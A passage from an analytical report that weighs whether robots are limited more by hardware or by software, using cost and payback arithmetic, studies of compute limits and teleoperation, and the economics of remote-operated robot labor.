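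Humanoids also lack their own safety standard. McKinsey's *Humanoid robots* explains that existing international guidelines cover robot arms and collaborative robots, while a standard for humanoids, with requirements on falls, is still in development. For now, Agility keeps its working robots in enclosures away from people. In a comment on Brooks's 2025 post, someone who appears to work for the company called its 24-month plan to get them out conservative. About a year later the robots were still enclosed, though Agility said they would come out soon. Jeff Burnstein, who heads the trade association A3, told Koetsier in *Humanoids and manufacturing* that he expects humanoids to become common in factories and warehouses within a decade, but probably not in homes anytime soon.

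Perfect software would remove only part of the problem. Better control would prevent many falls and might strain the motors less, but it can't reattach a cable or recharge a dead battery. One hardware option is to replace the legs with wheels. Newman notes that a wheeled robot can carry more weight, which helps with strength and endurance, and is less likely to fall over. Brad Porter, whose company makes a four-wheeled robot called Proxy, told the Automated podcast that the latest version lifts 200 pounds and that wheelchair motors in its base can move a 1,500-pound cart. Porter and Brooks both sell wheeled robots, so they have a commercial interest in favoring wheels. But wheeled robots can't climb stairs, step over clutter or lean into a cupboard, which matters a good deal in an old house and hardly at all in a modern warehouse.

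Robots without legs and fingers also seem much more durable. Brooks mentions that a Sawyer, one of Rethink's legless robots, shut down in an Oregon factory in late 2025 after 35,236 hours of operation, the equivalent of four years of continuous running. Understanding AI, which doesn't sell robots, expects companies to make legs safe eventually and calls manipulation the bigger barrier for robots of any shape.

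### Price

Edwards disagrees with Brooks about robot hands and considers them close enough for many uses. He thinks the question in the industry has moved from whether robots can do the work to whether a buyer can justify the cost. He says one leading developer put the cost of a humanoid at several hundred thousand dollars.

Suppose a humanoid costs $300,000 and replaces a $30-an-hour worker at full human speed. By the payback formula from Binder's case, it takes 250 weeks, or almost five years, to pay for itself if it works one 40-hour shift a week, and about 60 weeks if it works around the clock. Binder got six weeks because his robot costs a tenth as much. The long payback on a single shift is why Edwards says that only a business with several shifts could justify the cost. But he adds that such a business could spend the same money on specialized automation. The best humanoid demonstrations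 of parcel sorting reach around 1,000 picks an hour in controlled conditions, while specialized machines reach between 1,300 and nearly 3,000.

That comparison favors Edwards's conclusion and his company. Parcel sorting is a high-volume job for which engineers have already built good machines. Humanoids would be more valuable in jobs that no one has managed to automate, where they would compete with people and 1,000 picks an hour might be enough. Edwards also recommends having one person supervise 50 or more robots, which is close to what Plus One offers, but the arithmetic is sound. At $30 an hour, a supervisor shared among 50 robots costs 60 cents per robot-hour, while a full-time teleoperator costs as much as the worker the robot replaced.

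Perfect software would weaken the cost argument but not remove it. The robot's price would stay the same, but it would need little supervision and less work to fit into a workplace. The saving on integration could be large, because the sticker price has historically been well under half of the total cost of deploying a robot, according to Understanding AI. If the sticker price is 40% of the total, halving it lowers the total by only 20%, and much of the other 60% is work that better software could reduce.

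The best answer to Edwards is that his figures describe humanoids made in small numbers. Levine's arms cost $3,000 each and don't need to be mounted on legs. Edwards agrees that humanoid prices will fall with volume, and cites cheaper, less capable models from China as proof, although a US move to ban their import could keep American buyers from benefiting. But high prices make that volume hard to reach. K-Scale Labs, a San Francisco startup, tried to build low-cost humanoids and shut down in late 2025. Its former chief operating officer describes what happened in Xu (2026), *6 lessons I learned watching a robotics startup die from the inside*.

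The phrase "mostly ready" also calls for some caution. HRI Podcast's *The New Humanoids* (2024) replays an old recording of the inventor Meredith Thring saying that engineers can definitely solve every technical problem of the domestic robot, and that he lacks only a million pounds for a prototype. As far as the presenters know, he never built it.

### Factories and suppliers

Edwards thinks designing a humanoid and building hundreds of thousands of them are completely different skills, and he expects Tesla to lead because it has already spent years struggling to learn to mass-produce cars. Brooks doubts that anyone will produce humanoids at that scale quickly. In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, from August 2026, he writes that people assume supply chains, deployment and customer support will "just happen" once a product works. In his experience, software typically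 takes 20 years or more to spread, and hardware takes longer. He is especially scornful of a humanoid company's chief executive who forecast robots in 10% of American households by 2030.

A reader asked Brooks whether these cycles are getting shorter, and suggested ten years instead of fifty. Brooks replied that this was the "this time is different" mistake, which is a weak argument. He gives a better one in his January scorecard. The total number of launches of SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket grew from 46 to 582 in eight years, or 38% a year, which surprised him and which he considers very fast for any complex technology. At that rate, a stock of 100,000 suitable robot arms would take almost 29 years to reach a billion, far longer than the forum answer's prediction of billions of robots within a few years of perfect software. But rockets are a poor model for mass production, and Binder would compare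 robots with cars instead.

The claim about supply would hold in full even if software were perfect, but it hardly matters until software is that good. Once software had made it profitable to automate millions of jobs, the dispute would be about how fast investment could increase the number of robots.

Brooks's main example doesn't settle that. He first heard a talk about a self-driving car on a German freeway in 1987, and in 2026 Waymo had a license for only about 4,000 vehicles in San Francisco. But cars were plentiful throughout that time. Understanding AI lists buying and maintaining a fleet among the obstacles to robotaxis, along with legal resistance, but suggests that the biggest was probably the enormous number of unusual situations on the road.

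## The case that neither limit can be judged alone

The two cases so far assess the shortcomings of a robot's body and its software separately. A commenter in *Are robotics bottlenecked on hardware or software?*, a thread on the discussion forum LessWrong, argues that the two "aren't independent". With perfect software, the commenter says, fairly cheap hardware could do all sorts of tasks well. Since nobody has such software, builders pay for better sensors, soft or custom grippers, and controlled workplaces. Some of the apparent need for better hardware therefore comes from poor software. The body, in turn, affects what the software can learn and how large a model the robot can run.

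### Software in place of precision

Levine's argument that cheap visual feedback can replace precise joints is easy to put in symbols. If the robot's hand starts with an error $e_0$ and each correction by camera removes a fraction $k$ of what remains, then after $n$ corrections

$$e_n = (1-k)^n e_0$$

If each correction removes 30% of the remaining error ($k = 0.3$), seven corrections shrink a 6 mm error to half a millimeter, so the joints only have to move in roughly the right direction.

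Paradis, Hwang and colleagues (2020), in *Intermittent Visual Servoing*, tested this on a surgical robot with cable-driven instruments. The cables stretch, so an instrument can be up to 6 mm from the position the robot's sensors measure. The task was to move small blocks from one set of pegs to another. When the robot followed its planned path without camera feedback, it completed 72.6% of transfers with one instrument, 47.2% with a second and 31.3% with a third, although all three were the same type. The team then trained a network on 180 short human demonstrations, all with the first instrument, and used it to steer from camera images for about half a second before each grasp and release. Success rose to at least 99.2% with every instrument, and each transfer took about 1.5 seconds longer.

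A rival method, which learned how one instrument's cables behave, did almost as well on that instrument but scored only 28–82% on the others. The camera therefore made up for both imprecision and differences between copies of a tool. That should matter for cheap robots, whose parts vary and wear.

*Learning Fine-Grained Bimanual Manipulation with Low-Cost Hardware* (2023) applied the same idea to inexpensive off-the-shelf arms, and pointed out that people do delicate work without sensing their joint positions with industrial precision. Software between the model and the motor controller can also help. *APEX* (2026) describes a program that adjusts the model's commands to what the arm can follow. It cut tracking error by 41.2% and raised success rates by 4.8 to 25.8 percentage points without changing the arm or the model.

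Using software to make up for limited hardware can slow a robot down, though. Agrawal told Quanta Magazine that a driver could position a chair with a car by pushing it very slowly, and many robots avoid the need for force control in the same way. Sometimes the software also needs a new sensor. In *Eye-in-Finger* (2025), a robot handling LEGO bricks began to fail often once its calibration was off by more than 0.8 mm. With a camera in its finger, it succeeded every time with errors of up to 2.0 mm, beyond which the camera's view became too obstructed.

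A controller can occasionally get the missing information by moving. *Fine Manipulation Using a Tactile Skin* (2024) reports that a hand without touch feedback could determine which way a bolt was pointing from its joint angles as it wiggled the bolt. This didn't work for a marble, whose position error grew to 4 or 5 mm within eight seconds without touch feedback. With touch feedback, the error fell from 1.5 mm to about 0.5 mm.

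### Bodies that survive learning

Sangbae Kim's actuators are an example of hardware that made better software possible. A conventional robot joint has a small, fast motor behind a gearbox. If the gearbox reduces the motor's speed by a factor $N$, an outside force on the joint has to overcome the motor's inertia multiplied by $N^2$. That factor is 10,000 at a gear ratio of 100:1, but only 100 at 10:1. With the higher ratio, the gears bear the impact when a leg hits the ground unexpectedly. Kim's design, called quasi-direct drive, uses little gearing and lets the controller make the joint springy. The motor current is also a good measure of the force at the joint, which, according to Kuindersma, allows builders to leave out separate force sensors.

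Jonathan Hurst of Agility Robotics described the resulting method to Quanta Magazine as starting with such a motor, letting a neural network practice a million times in simulation, and then putting the network on the robot. Kim calls the hardware "the enabler" of learned walking.

Most of the practice happens in simulation, where falls do no damage, so the robot has to survive only the real trials that follow. The motor's predictability may matter as much as its toughness, because a real motor, unlike a simulated one, often doesn't deliver exactly the force the network commands.

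Singh, Xie and colleagues (2023) showed in *Learning Bipedal Walking for Humanoids with Current Feedback* that software can also deal with some of this. Until then, learned walking had mostly worked on four-legged robots and light two-legged ones with little gearing. Their robot, HRP-5P, weighs 105 kg and has joints that are hard to push from outside. They deliberately made the simulated motors inaccurate and let the network read the current in each motor, so that it learned to compensate. After training for speeds up to 0.4 meters per second, the real robot walked. So Kim is probably right about how the field advanced, but his motors were not strictly necessary for slow walking.

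### Robots as a source of data

Levine wants cheap, reliable robots partly for the data they record, which is still scarce. In 2025 he told Patel that his company's robot data was between 10 and 100 times smaller than the datasets used to train models on images and text.

How much a cheaper arm reduces the cost of data depends on whether the arm needs an operator. At $30 an hour, an operator who controls one arm for 2,000 hours a year earns $60,000. The first year of data then costs $90,000 with a $30,000 arm and $63,000 with a $3,000 arm, so the same money buys only 43% more data when the arm is ten times cheaper. If the robot records data while it works without an operator, and the arm is the main expense, the same money buys almost ten times as much data.

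But customers will only want an unsupervised robot if its software is already fairly good. Levine describes a flywheel in which useful robots gather experience, the experience improves the model, and the better model makes more robots useful. He thinks when this starts matters more than when robots are finished. More robots will not automatically produce the right data, however. Levine said that going from ten tasks to a hundred mostly requires more of the same data, but that his company did not yet fully know which data would make robots faster, more robust and better at handling rare situations.

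### The computer a robot can carry

A mobile robot's battery has to power its computer, and its body has to get rid of the heat. NVIDIA's Jetson AGX Thor, a computer for robots, draws up to 130 watts, while a top desktop graphics card can draw 575. *End-to-End Vision-Language-Action Policies for Autonomous Lunar Rover Docking* (2026) calculates that the same model needs at least 108 milliseconds per decision on the card and at least 340 on Thor.

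The calculation adds up the time for each part $o$ of the model:

$$T = \sum_o \max\left(\frac{\text{operations}_o}{\text{operations per second}},\ \frac{\text{bytes}_o}{\text{bytes per second}}\right)$$

Each part of a model takes as long as its arithmetic or its memory traffic, whichever is slower. On Thor the limit is usually the memory, which NVIDIA chose for its low power use. The action expert of π0, an early Physical Intelligence model, has 300 million parameters of two bytes each, or 0.6 gigabytes. Thor reads them from memory ten times per decision, which takes 22 milliseconds at 270 gigabytes a second. *How Fast Can I Run My VLA?* (Jiang, Clemons and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar estimate of 26 milliseconds for this stage.

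A team at NVIDIA regards ten decisions a second as acceptable. It estimates that Thor could run π0, which has 2.7 billion parameters, 19 times a second, but a 9.1-billion-parameter version only 3.9 times and a 16.7-billion-parameter version 2.1 times. A data-center chip could run an 81-billion-parameter version 9.6 times a second. Memory also slows the model. If π0 took account of 1,000 earlier moments, Thor would manage 1.3 decisions a second, which is a problem for long jobs. These estimates are upper bounds, and a carefully tuned program on a desktop card reached 73–83% of the predicted speed.

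*VLA-HWBench* (Xu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) measured 18 published models on robot computers, and its results make hardware look less like the limit. On Thor, only 10 of 19 configurations kept up with a robot that takes 20 commands a second. But parameter count explained at most 15% of the variation in delay. One model was 53 times slower than another of similar size because it wrote out its commands one token at a time. For Physical Intelligence's π0.5, better software on the same computer cut the delay from 318 to 44 milliseconds. Jiang and colleagues found that size matters, but the findings differ because they enlarged a single design, whereas Xu and colleagues compared many designs, some of them wasteful. Size probably becomes the limit once developers have removed the waste.

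Compressing a model makes it faster but may not extend battery life. *LoopQ* (2026) reports that compression never reduced the energy Thor used over a set of simulated tasks.

A robot can also use a computer located elsewhere. Jiang and colleagues calculate that a consumer graphics card connected by WiFi responds sooner than an onboard Thor. Levine expects both cheap robots that rely on remote computers and become "dumber" when the connection is poor, and costlier ones that carry their own computers for places without a reliable network, such as building sites. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Enabling the Robotic Revolution*, conclude that responsive humanoids need substantially more computing speed, memory bandwidth and power efficiency than current systems provide. Three of the four authors also wrote the NVIDIA study, and NVIDIA sells the chips, but readers can easily check the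 memory arithmetic.

### Return on investment and divided jobs

Two other answers in the LessWrong thread reject both options. In one, the commenter writes that robots are "bottlenecked on ROI" (return on investment) because people are still far cheaper for many jobs. The commenter adds that software becomes profitable sooner than hardware and gains more from being general. A general machine is more complex and needs more maintenance than a purpose-built one, so the purpose-built machine does fewer jobs but does them more cheaply or reliably.

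When someone replied that this sounded like a hardware bottleneck, the commenter agreed but said cost and flexibility mattered more than capability. That correction seems right. Better software or better hardware could raise the return, so a company that knows only that robots don't pay can't tell which to improve.

Robot software could be general even if each robot's body is simple and specialized. Popular Science's *Do humanoids dream of becoming human* describes MARVEL, a four-legged shipyard robot with magnetic feet that climbs steel walls at 0.7 meters per second. A humanoid body would not be a sensible way to do that. Levine wants the same variety of bodies, with one general model that developers can plug into any of them. But software may also be slow to pay off. Brooks, who expects hardware to be slower still, notes that Linux was free from 1991 but Microsoft adopted it only in 2012.

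The other answer blames the way employers bundle tasks into jobs. The commenter says that a robot janitor is extremely hard to build, but that simple machines can already mop floors, stack chairs and change light bulbs. The commenter argues that employers should therefore split the janitor's job into a hundred tasks and buy a fleet of such machines, and calls refusing to do so "irrationality".

Employers may have a better reason to prefer one general robot to a separate machine for each task. A hundred tasks in an eight-hour shift take an average of 4.8 minutes each, so most of the machines would stand idle almost all day. For all hundred to cost no more than one general robot at Binder's figure of $30,000, they could average at most $300 each. Separate machines work where one task fills the day, as mopping does in a large hospital.

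Even a simple robot with enough work to fill its day may spread slowly. A speaker in Asterisk's discussion recalls visiting Starship, whose delivery robot is a box on wheels that carries lunches at four miles an hour. It worked well, and he wrote that such robots seemed about to be everywhere. Six years later the company is far bigger, but the robots are not everywhere. He can't say exactly why, though he doesn't think the hardware needed a breakthrough.

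### Substitutes, complements and the binding constraint

Whether one can still speak of a bottleneck depends on how the two inputs combine. Let $f(s,h)$ be a robot's success with software $s$ and hardware $h$, where 0 is the worse version and 1 the better. Then

$$I = [f(1,1)-f(1,0)] - [f(0,1)-f(0,0)]$$

compares what better hardware adds under good software with what it adds under poor software. If $I$ is negative, the inputs are substitutes, and if it is positive, they are complements. Two experiments give an example of each:

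| Task and software | Worse hardware | Better hardware | Gain from hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving blocks, no camera correction | 31.3% | 72.6% | 41.3 points |
| Moving blocks, camera correction | 99.2% | 99.2% | 0 |
| Contact tasks, ordinary π0 | 37.3% | 40.2% | 2.9 points |
| Contact tasks, software built for force | Not tested | 60.5% | Unknown |

The first two rows come from Paradis and colleagues, with the third instrument as the worse hardware and the first as the better. $I$ is −41.3 points, partly because no robot can score above 100%.

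The other two rows come from *ForceVLA* (2025), in which a robot arm inserted plugs, pumped bottles, wiped a board and peeled cucumbers, with and without a force signal. The signal raised the success rate of ordinary π0 by only 2.9 percentage points. It cut that of the π0-FAST variant from 31.0% to 14.2%, probably because the new input disrupted what the model had already learned. Software designed around the signal reached 60.5%. Hardware and software are complements here if the signal helped this software more than it helped π0. That is true if the software would have scored below 57.6% without the signal, which seems likely because it was designed to use it.

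The limiting factor can differ between tasks on the same robot. *ForceVLA2* (2026) reports that an extra force input slightly reduced success at cleaning a board, a task that required only one switch between position control and force control.

One input can still be binding if improving it is the only change that would help. Before Kim's motors became available, a better learning algorithm mostly left researchers with a broken robot, so hardware was close to binding for learned walking. In the block task, starting with the worst instrument, adding camera correction gains 67.9 points and switching to the best instrument gains 41.3. Since either change helps, neither input is strictly binding, and a buyer should ask which improvement costs less. If ForceVLA's software adds almost nothing without the force signal, neither the software nor the signal is worth much alone, and a company that tests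 them one at a time could wrongly reject both.

The time period also matters. A company can retrain a model within a month but can't redesign a hand that quickly, so over a month it makes sense to ask what software could do with the existing body. Over ten years, better software would also change which bodies people build, since manufacturers could drop the precise gearboxes and special sensors that today's software needs. The perfect-software case holds bodies and their prices fixed, so it probably understates what better software would do over ten years.

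## What remotely controlled robots show about hardware

The claim that today's robot bodies could do many useful tasks with better software rests mostly on teleoperation. If a robot folds a shirt while a person controls it, its body can evidently fold a shirt. Robot builders use the same reasoning. Sanctuary AI, which makes humanoids, says in *AI Robotics and the Case for Teleoperation* that its staff operate the robots partly to test the hands, since training an AI to pick up a glass is a waste of time if the hand can't grasp one.

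### What a success and a failure prove

Let $C$ be the set of tasks that a body could do under the best possible control, and let $O$ be the set of tasks that one operator manages through one interface. The operator is one of the possible controllers, so

$$O \subseteq C$$

If an operator completes a task through the robot, the task is in $O$ and therefore in $C$. A task that operators fail at is outside $O$ but may still be in $C$, because operators usually can't feel what the robot touches, have to judge depth from camera images, and see the result of each command a moment late.

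In *Contact Imitation Interface* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026), an operator using hand tracking tried for 15 minutes to make a robot hand pick up a flat coin and never succeeded. The researchers also recorded people picking up coins with their own fingers while wearing fingertip modules with the same contact surface and camera as the robot's, and trained a network on 187 of these recordings. Under the network's control, two different robot hands each lifted the coin in 17 of 20 trials. Judging the hardware by the operator's results would therefore have underestimated it. But without the fingertip images, the network never lifted a coin, so the hands may have needed those extra cameras as well as better control.

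Throwing gives a similar result. In *Universal Manipulation Interface* (2024), an operator steering a robot with a 3D mouse made no successful tosses in 15 minutes. A robot trained on demonstrations with a hand-held gripper succeeded in 69 of 120 attempts, even without the team's correction for delays.

When an operator standing beside the robot completes a task, their success shows that the arms and hands can make the movements, but not that the robot's own sensors could guide them. The operator sees the scene directly, often from a better angle than the robot's cameras. Videos can also leave out failed attempts.

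Even an honest, unedited, successful demonstration does not show how much work the robot could do in a shift, how long it would last or what it would cost.

### From nuclear manipulators to bartenders

People have done skilled work through machines for a long time. Binder notes that remote manipulators have handled radioactive material since the late 1940s, and that remotely controlled submersibles have built structures underwater. *Experimental Assessment of Human-Robot Teaming for Multi-Step Remote Manipulation with Expert Operators* (2020) adds bomb disposal and the robot arm on the International Space Station. These uses are better evidence of hardware durability than any humanoid demonstration, because customers have paid for them over decades. However, they are poor evidence about cost, because customers often couldn't safely send a person instead.

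Some of the best measurements come from surgical robots. In *Applying Depth-Sensing to Automated Surgical Manipulation with a da Vinci Robot* (2020), surgical resident Danyal Fer moved blocks between pegs, much as in the experiments of Paradis and colleagues. Across two runs of each version, he averaged 61.0 seconds with one robot arm and 41.5 seconds with two, significantly faster than the team's automated system. When a block hit a peg, he lifted it and tried again, though he still had one failure with one arm and four with two. Fer and the automated system used the same robot, so the difference in speed came from the control.

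*A Controlled Comparison of Manual and Teleoperated Intraocular Instrument Motion* (2026) timed people moving an eye-surgery instrument by hand and through a remotely controlled robot. On their fourth attempt, the median time was 37.2 seconds by hand and 111.0 seconds through the robot. The instrument's tip moved a quarter as fast through the robot, though it took a path about a fifth shorter. The gap in time was still shrinking by about 27 seconds with each attempt, so more practice would probably have reduced it further.

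The best-known home demonstration is the video Levine described to Fridman, in which Stanford's PR1 robot tidied up and brought a beer to someone on the couch. Levine dated the video to 2004, but it was probably made a few years later, because the PR1's builders published its design in 2008. Either way, the robot's hardware could do these chores under remote control long before any software could direct it to do them.

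The US military's research agency, DARPA, set up its Robotics Challenge after the Fukushima nuclear disaster. In the 2015 contest, robots had an hour to complete a fixed course of eight tasks, including driving a car, opening a door, cutting a hole in a wall, crossing rubble and climbing stairs (Hawes, 2015, *We can build remote-controlled rescue robots*). More than 20 teams took part, and the winner, from the Korean university KAIST, finished in just under 45 minutes. People decided what the robots should do, and on some teams they even chose where the robot put its feet.

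Hawes thinks the teams used so little autonomy because the hardware was very difficult to build and operate. A humanoid that pushes a power tool into a wall has to shift its balance at the same time, and it may have more than 30 joints to coordinate. He contrasts this with DARPA's earlier competition for self-driving cars, whose teams could concentrate on high-level software because engineers had been building good cars for a century. In 2015, then, humanoids were slow even when people controlled them. Some of what Hawes counts as a hardware problem is low-level control, which this report counts as software, and learned walking has since solved much of it.

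At the 2022 finals of the ANA Avatar XPRIZE, a competition for remotely controlled robots, a team from the University of Bonn completed all ten tasks in under six minutes. The tasks included using a power drill and finding a rough stone by touch. The course was different from DARPA's, so comparing the two times doesn't measure progress. But the Bonn result shows that a remotely controlled robot can work at a tolerable pace when its operator has good feedback.

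Cheap machines can do a lot too. With ALOHA, the inexpensive pair of arms introduced in *Learning Fine-Grained Bimanual Manipulation with Low-Cost Hardware*, the operator moves two small "leader" arms and the robot's arms copy them. Mobile ALOHA puts the arms on a wheeled base. Liang, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Universal Manipulation Exoskeleton* that ALOHA's operators can't feel the forces on the robot's arms, so what people have done with it probably understates what the arms can do. Operators have also done tasks with robot hands that have several fingers. In *DexPilot* (2019), an operator used one to take money out of a wallet, while only cameras tracked the operator's bare hand.

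In October 2024, Tesla's Optimus humanoids served drinks at a company event. Understanding AI concludes that people were apparently controlling the robots, and that the hardware was good enough for bartending but the software was not. That conclusion seems fair for pouring and handing over drinks.

All these tasks belong in $C$, and they are varied enough to rule out the idea that robot bodies can do little. But to call those bodies adequate, we would need evidence that they can do a *large share* of useful manual work. None of these demonstrations used a random sample of tasks from ordinary jobs. Engineers chose most of the tasks, and engineers tend to choose tasks they think the robot can do.

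### The same robot through different controls

Several recent experiments kept the same robot and changed only how people controlled it. In *TypeTele* (2025), five people tried to make a robot hand grasp the handle of a frying pan. They succeeded in 5 of 25 attempts with a system that translated their hand movements into the robot's, and in 22 of 25 with one organized around types of manipulation.

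*DexDirect* (2026) found an even larger difference. In the same amount of time, participants completed 481 demonstrations by guiding the robot's arm directly by hand, 151 through a remote interface called TeleDex, and 28 through another called AnyTeleop. Nobody using AnyTeleop could wipe a whiteboard or type on a keyboard. They couldn't judge how far the robot's hand was from the board, and the robot responded so late that a brief press often registered as several. With direct guidance, the same robot typed successfully 71% of the time.

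In a third experiment, *DEX-Mouse* (Koh, Jung and colleagues, 2026) compared a robot hand strapped to each participant's forearm with the same hand on a separate robot arm. Averaged over three control devices, the eight participants succeeded in 76% of trials with the hand on their own arm and 46% with it on the robot arm. Successful trials took 11.2 and 19.4 seconds, respectively. The gap in success rate was widest for putting a nail into a fitted hole, at 55% versus 11%. Part of that loss may come from the robot arm, which only the remote version used.

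Lack of touch is a main reason for these losses. *Exo-ViHa* (2025) reports that operators wiping a whiteboard remotely either pressed too hard or held the eraser off the board. The 2020 study of expert operators cites an experiment on feeling for hard spots in soft tissue. Teleoperation was faster than three more automated methods but applied the most force.

Liang and colleagues gave operators some of this sense back with a wearable frame, whose joint motors push against the operator's arms when the robot's arms meet resistance. Wearing the frame, a blindfolded operator could use the robot to draw a sword from its sheath. The team also timed operators flipping a box upright against a wall, which requires steady pressure. Operators worked 3.3 times as fast with force feedback as without it, and reached 71% of the speed of people using their own hands.

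Those two figures put an upper limit on the delay caused by the robot's body. If the task takes 1 minute by hand, it takes $1/0.71 = 1.41$ minutes with feedback and $3.3 \times 1.41 = 4.65$ minutes without. Feedback removes 3.24 of the 3.65 extra minutes, or 89%. The arms, the gripper and the remaining faults of the interface together account for at most the other 0.41 minutes. All three times include putting the box back, which makes the robot look somewhat closer to human speed than it is. Liang and colleagues also designed the device and chose a task in which force matters a great deal.

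*DexTeleop-0* (2026) reported less encouraging results for a controller that senses contact and automatically corrects the robot's fingers while a person steers. It helped with some steps of jobs such as meshing gears and inserting pegs, but not for every operator. The controller adjusted only the fingers, so it could not fix a bad approach by the arm.

Most force feedback is also still crude. *RUMI* (Avdiu, Bien et al., 2026) describes a new device that looks like the gripper it controls. When the remote gripper touches something, a small motor locks the handle. The device then measures how hard the operator keeps squeezing and sends that to the robot as a force command, while vibration gives the operator a rough idea of the load. The operator doesn't feel which way the object is pushing or twisting. Until interfaces are much better, remote control will underestimate what robot hands can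 do, especially on the delicate tasks where people disagree about it.

### Separating the gripper from the interface

A remotely controlled robot is slower than a person for at least two reasons. It has a simple gripper instead of a hand, and its operator works through an imperfect interface. Perfect software would remove the interface problem, but the robot would still be limited by its gripper.

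A few researchers have timed the same task in three ways: with bare hands, with a robot-style gripper that the person holds like a tool, and by teleoperation. The slowdown then splits into two factors:

$$\frac{T_{\text{teleoperation}}}{T_{\text{hand}}} = \frac{T_{\text{gripper}}}{T_{\text{hand}}} \times \frac{T_{\text{teleoperation}}}{T_{\text{gripper}}}$$

*ActiveUMI* (2025) gives the clearest figures. Guiding a long rope into a box took 2.06 times as long with hand-held grippers as with bare hands, and 3.27 times as long by teleoperation. If the job took 60 seconds by hand, it would take 124 seconds with the grippers and 196 seconds by teleoperation. The grippers would add 64 seconds, and the interface and the robot's arms together would add another 72.

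| Task | Gripper compared with hand | Teleoperation compared with gripper | Teleoperation compared with hand | Gripper's share of the extra time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guiding a rope into a box | 2.06 | 1.59 | 3.27 | 47% |
| Folding a shirt | 1.49 | 1.77 | 2.63 | 30% |
| Arranging a cup and saucer | 2.08 | More than 3 | More than 6.2 | At most 21% |

The first two rows come from *ActiveUMI* and the third from *Universal Manipulation Interface*. The latter measured how many demonstrations one person completed in 15 minutes, including the time to reset the objects. People working with bare hands reset the objects much faster because they were standing next to them, so the third row overstates the total slowdown.

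On these three tasks, a robot with simple grippers and perfect control might take 1.5 to 2 times as long as a person. A robot that slow could still do paid work. Binder's robot would pay for itself in six weeks at full human speed, in about 12 weeks at the speed of the hand-held grippers in the rope task, and in about 19 weeks at the speed of teleoperation.

This split is rough. Teleoperation adds a robot arm as well as an interface, so the table counts a slow arm against the interface although the arm is hardware. People holding a gripper can also feel the object through the handle, which a robot without force sensors can't do. Both of these make hardware look better than it is. But *Universal Manipulation Interface* attributes part of the gripper's slowness to its weight and bulk, which make hardware look worse than it is because they tire a person's arm more than a robot's.

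People also need time to learn how to use a gripper. *On Hand-Held Grippers and the Morphological Gap in Human Manipulation Demonstration* (2023) found that people do some tasks quite differently with grippers than with their hands. To turn trousers inside out, for example, they hold the fabric with one gripper and pull the leg through bit by bit with the other. A controller that had practiced such methods for thousands of hours might lose less time than the people in these experiments did.

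Studies without the middle condition all show a large total loss. In *RoboPaint* (2026), trained operators using teleoperation took 2.57 times as long as people working directly for simple pick-and-place, and up to 5.33 times as long for harder tasks such as clearing tables and folding clothes. In *HuMI* (2026), users with more than ten hours of experience recorded 60 valid demonstrations of drawing a sword in 15 minutes without the robot, and 18 while controlling a humanoid. *DexViTac* (2026) reports average times of 13.1 seconds by hand and 112.3 seconds by teleoperation, which is almost nine times as long. But it also reports 84 teleoperated demonstrations an hour, or one every 43 seconds, which would be just over three times as long. The lower ratio fits better with the other studies.

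These losses matter for autonomous robots too, because many of them learn from teleoperated demonstrations. In *How to avoid the teleoperation trap in robotics development* (Rudin, 2026), the head of the robot-software company Flexion says that operators who lack touch and depth move slowly and overcorrect, and that robots learn these habits from them. He sells a rival method, learning by trial and error in simulation, but the timings support his claim. Physical Intelligence's robot took four to ten times as long as a person to do Holson's chores, and some of that slowness may have come from the demonstrations it was trained on.

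### Why remote workers don't already run robots everywhere

If robot bodies were capable and cheap, companies could deploy them without waiting for better software, by hiring people in low-wage countries to control robots in high-wage ones. Large fleets of such robots should exist by now. Their absence suggests that robot bodies are still too limited or too expensive.

Whether it does depends on some arithmetic. Let $w$ be the wage of the local worker, $w_r$ the wage of the remote operator, $c$ the hourly cost of the robot, and $m$ the number of hours of teleoperation needed to match one hour of local work. Remote labor pays if

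$$m\,(w_r + c) < w$$

Suppose a local worker earns $30 an hour, a remote operator earns $3 (an invented figure), and the work takes three times as long by remote control, which is typical of the experiments above. The robot has to cost less than $7 an hour to save money. The Sarcos lease that Byrnes found came to about $31 an hour over a normal working month, or $7 if the robot never stopped, so it would at best break even. An operator who earned $30 an hour would cost $90 for each hour of local work replaced, before any spending on the robot.

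Two of Levine's $3,000 arms look much better. If they last only 2,000 hours, they cost $3 an hour, and the work a $30-an-hour employee does in an hour costs $3 \times (3 + 3) = \$18$. With those numbers, companies are ignoring a 40% saving. But if the arms are only 40% of the cost of deployment, the share used earlier for Edwards's case, the hourly cost rises to $7.50 and the same work costs $31.50, slightly more than the employee. The objection is therefore good evidence that an *installed* robot isn't yet cheap enough to make up for a threefold slowdown, but weak evidence that the body can't do the work.

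Delay makes remote operation a harder business. A signal in optical fiber travels about 200,000 kilometers a second, so a round trip to an operator 10,000 kilometers away takes at least a tenth of a second, and cameras, computers and networks add more. The typing failures in *DexDirect* show that late responses can disrupt quick movements. Companies that hire operators farther away for lower wages have to accept more delay. Delay matters less for picking up boxes than for catching something that slips, so it can explain the absence of some remote jobs, but not all.

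Needing one operator per robot is a more general problem, because the company employs as many people as before and has given them a slower tool. The economics change if a person steps in only when a robot fails, as with Edwards's shared supervisors. Telexistence, a Tokyo company whose robots restock drinks in Japanese convenience stores, has operators in the Philippines who take over when a robot gets into trouble. Its experience suggests that distance and low wages are not a problem in themselves, and that remote labor becomes attractive once the software is fairly good.

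1X has offered to have an employee remotely control buyers' NEO humanoids at home for chores that the robots can't yet do alone. Understanding AI expects that some of the home robots due by the end of 2026 will rely heavily on teleoperation. Privacy is a serious obstacle in homes, since a stranger sees the inside of the house through the robot's cameras. Few people would object to a remote operator seeing inside a warehouse, but warehouses don't have large remotely controlled fleets either.

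Low volumes are the weakest reply, because companies would order more robots if remote labor were clearly profitable. Few suitable robots exist, and an operations center needs many of them to cover its costs. That could explain a delay of a few years, but useful remote manipulators have existed for more than seventy years.

Growing numbers of low-wage operators control robots, but mostly to produce training data. Rudin says companies in China, India, Europe and the United States now sell such data, and that much of the billions recently raised for humanoids pays for people to operate them. He asks why these people don't just do the tasks themselves, if the robots will always need them. Investors are evidently betting that the robots will eventually work without operators. For now, recordings of a robot doing a task such as folding towels seem to be worth more than the task itself. This shows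 that the hardware is good enough for training, but it is little evidence of whether the robots could do the tasks profitably.

The absence of remotely controlled fleets would be better evidence about hardware if interfaces improved. If force feedback reduced the slowdown on ordinary jobs to 1.4, as it did for flipping boxes, the $31.50 in the example would fall to $14.70, about half the local wage. If remote fleets still didn't appear, delay and privacy could explain only some of the gap. Breakdowns, installation costs and jobs that the robots' bodies can't do would become much more likely explanations.

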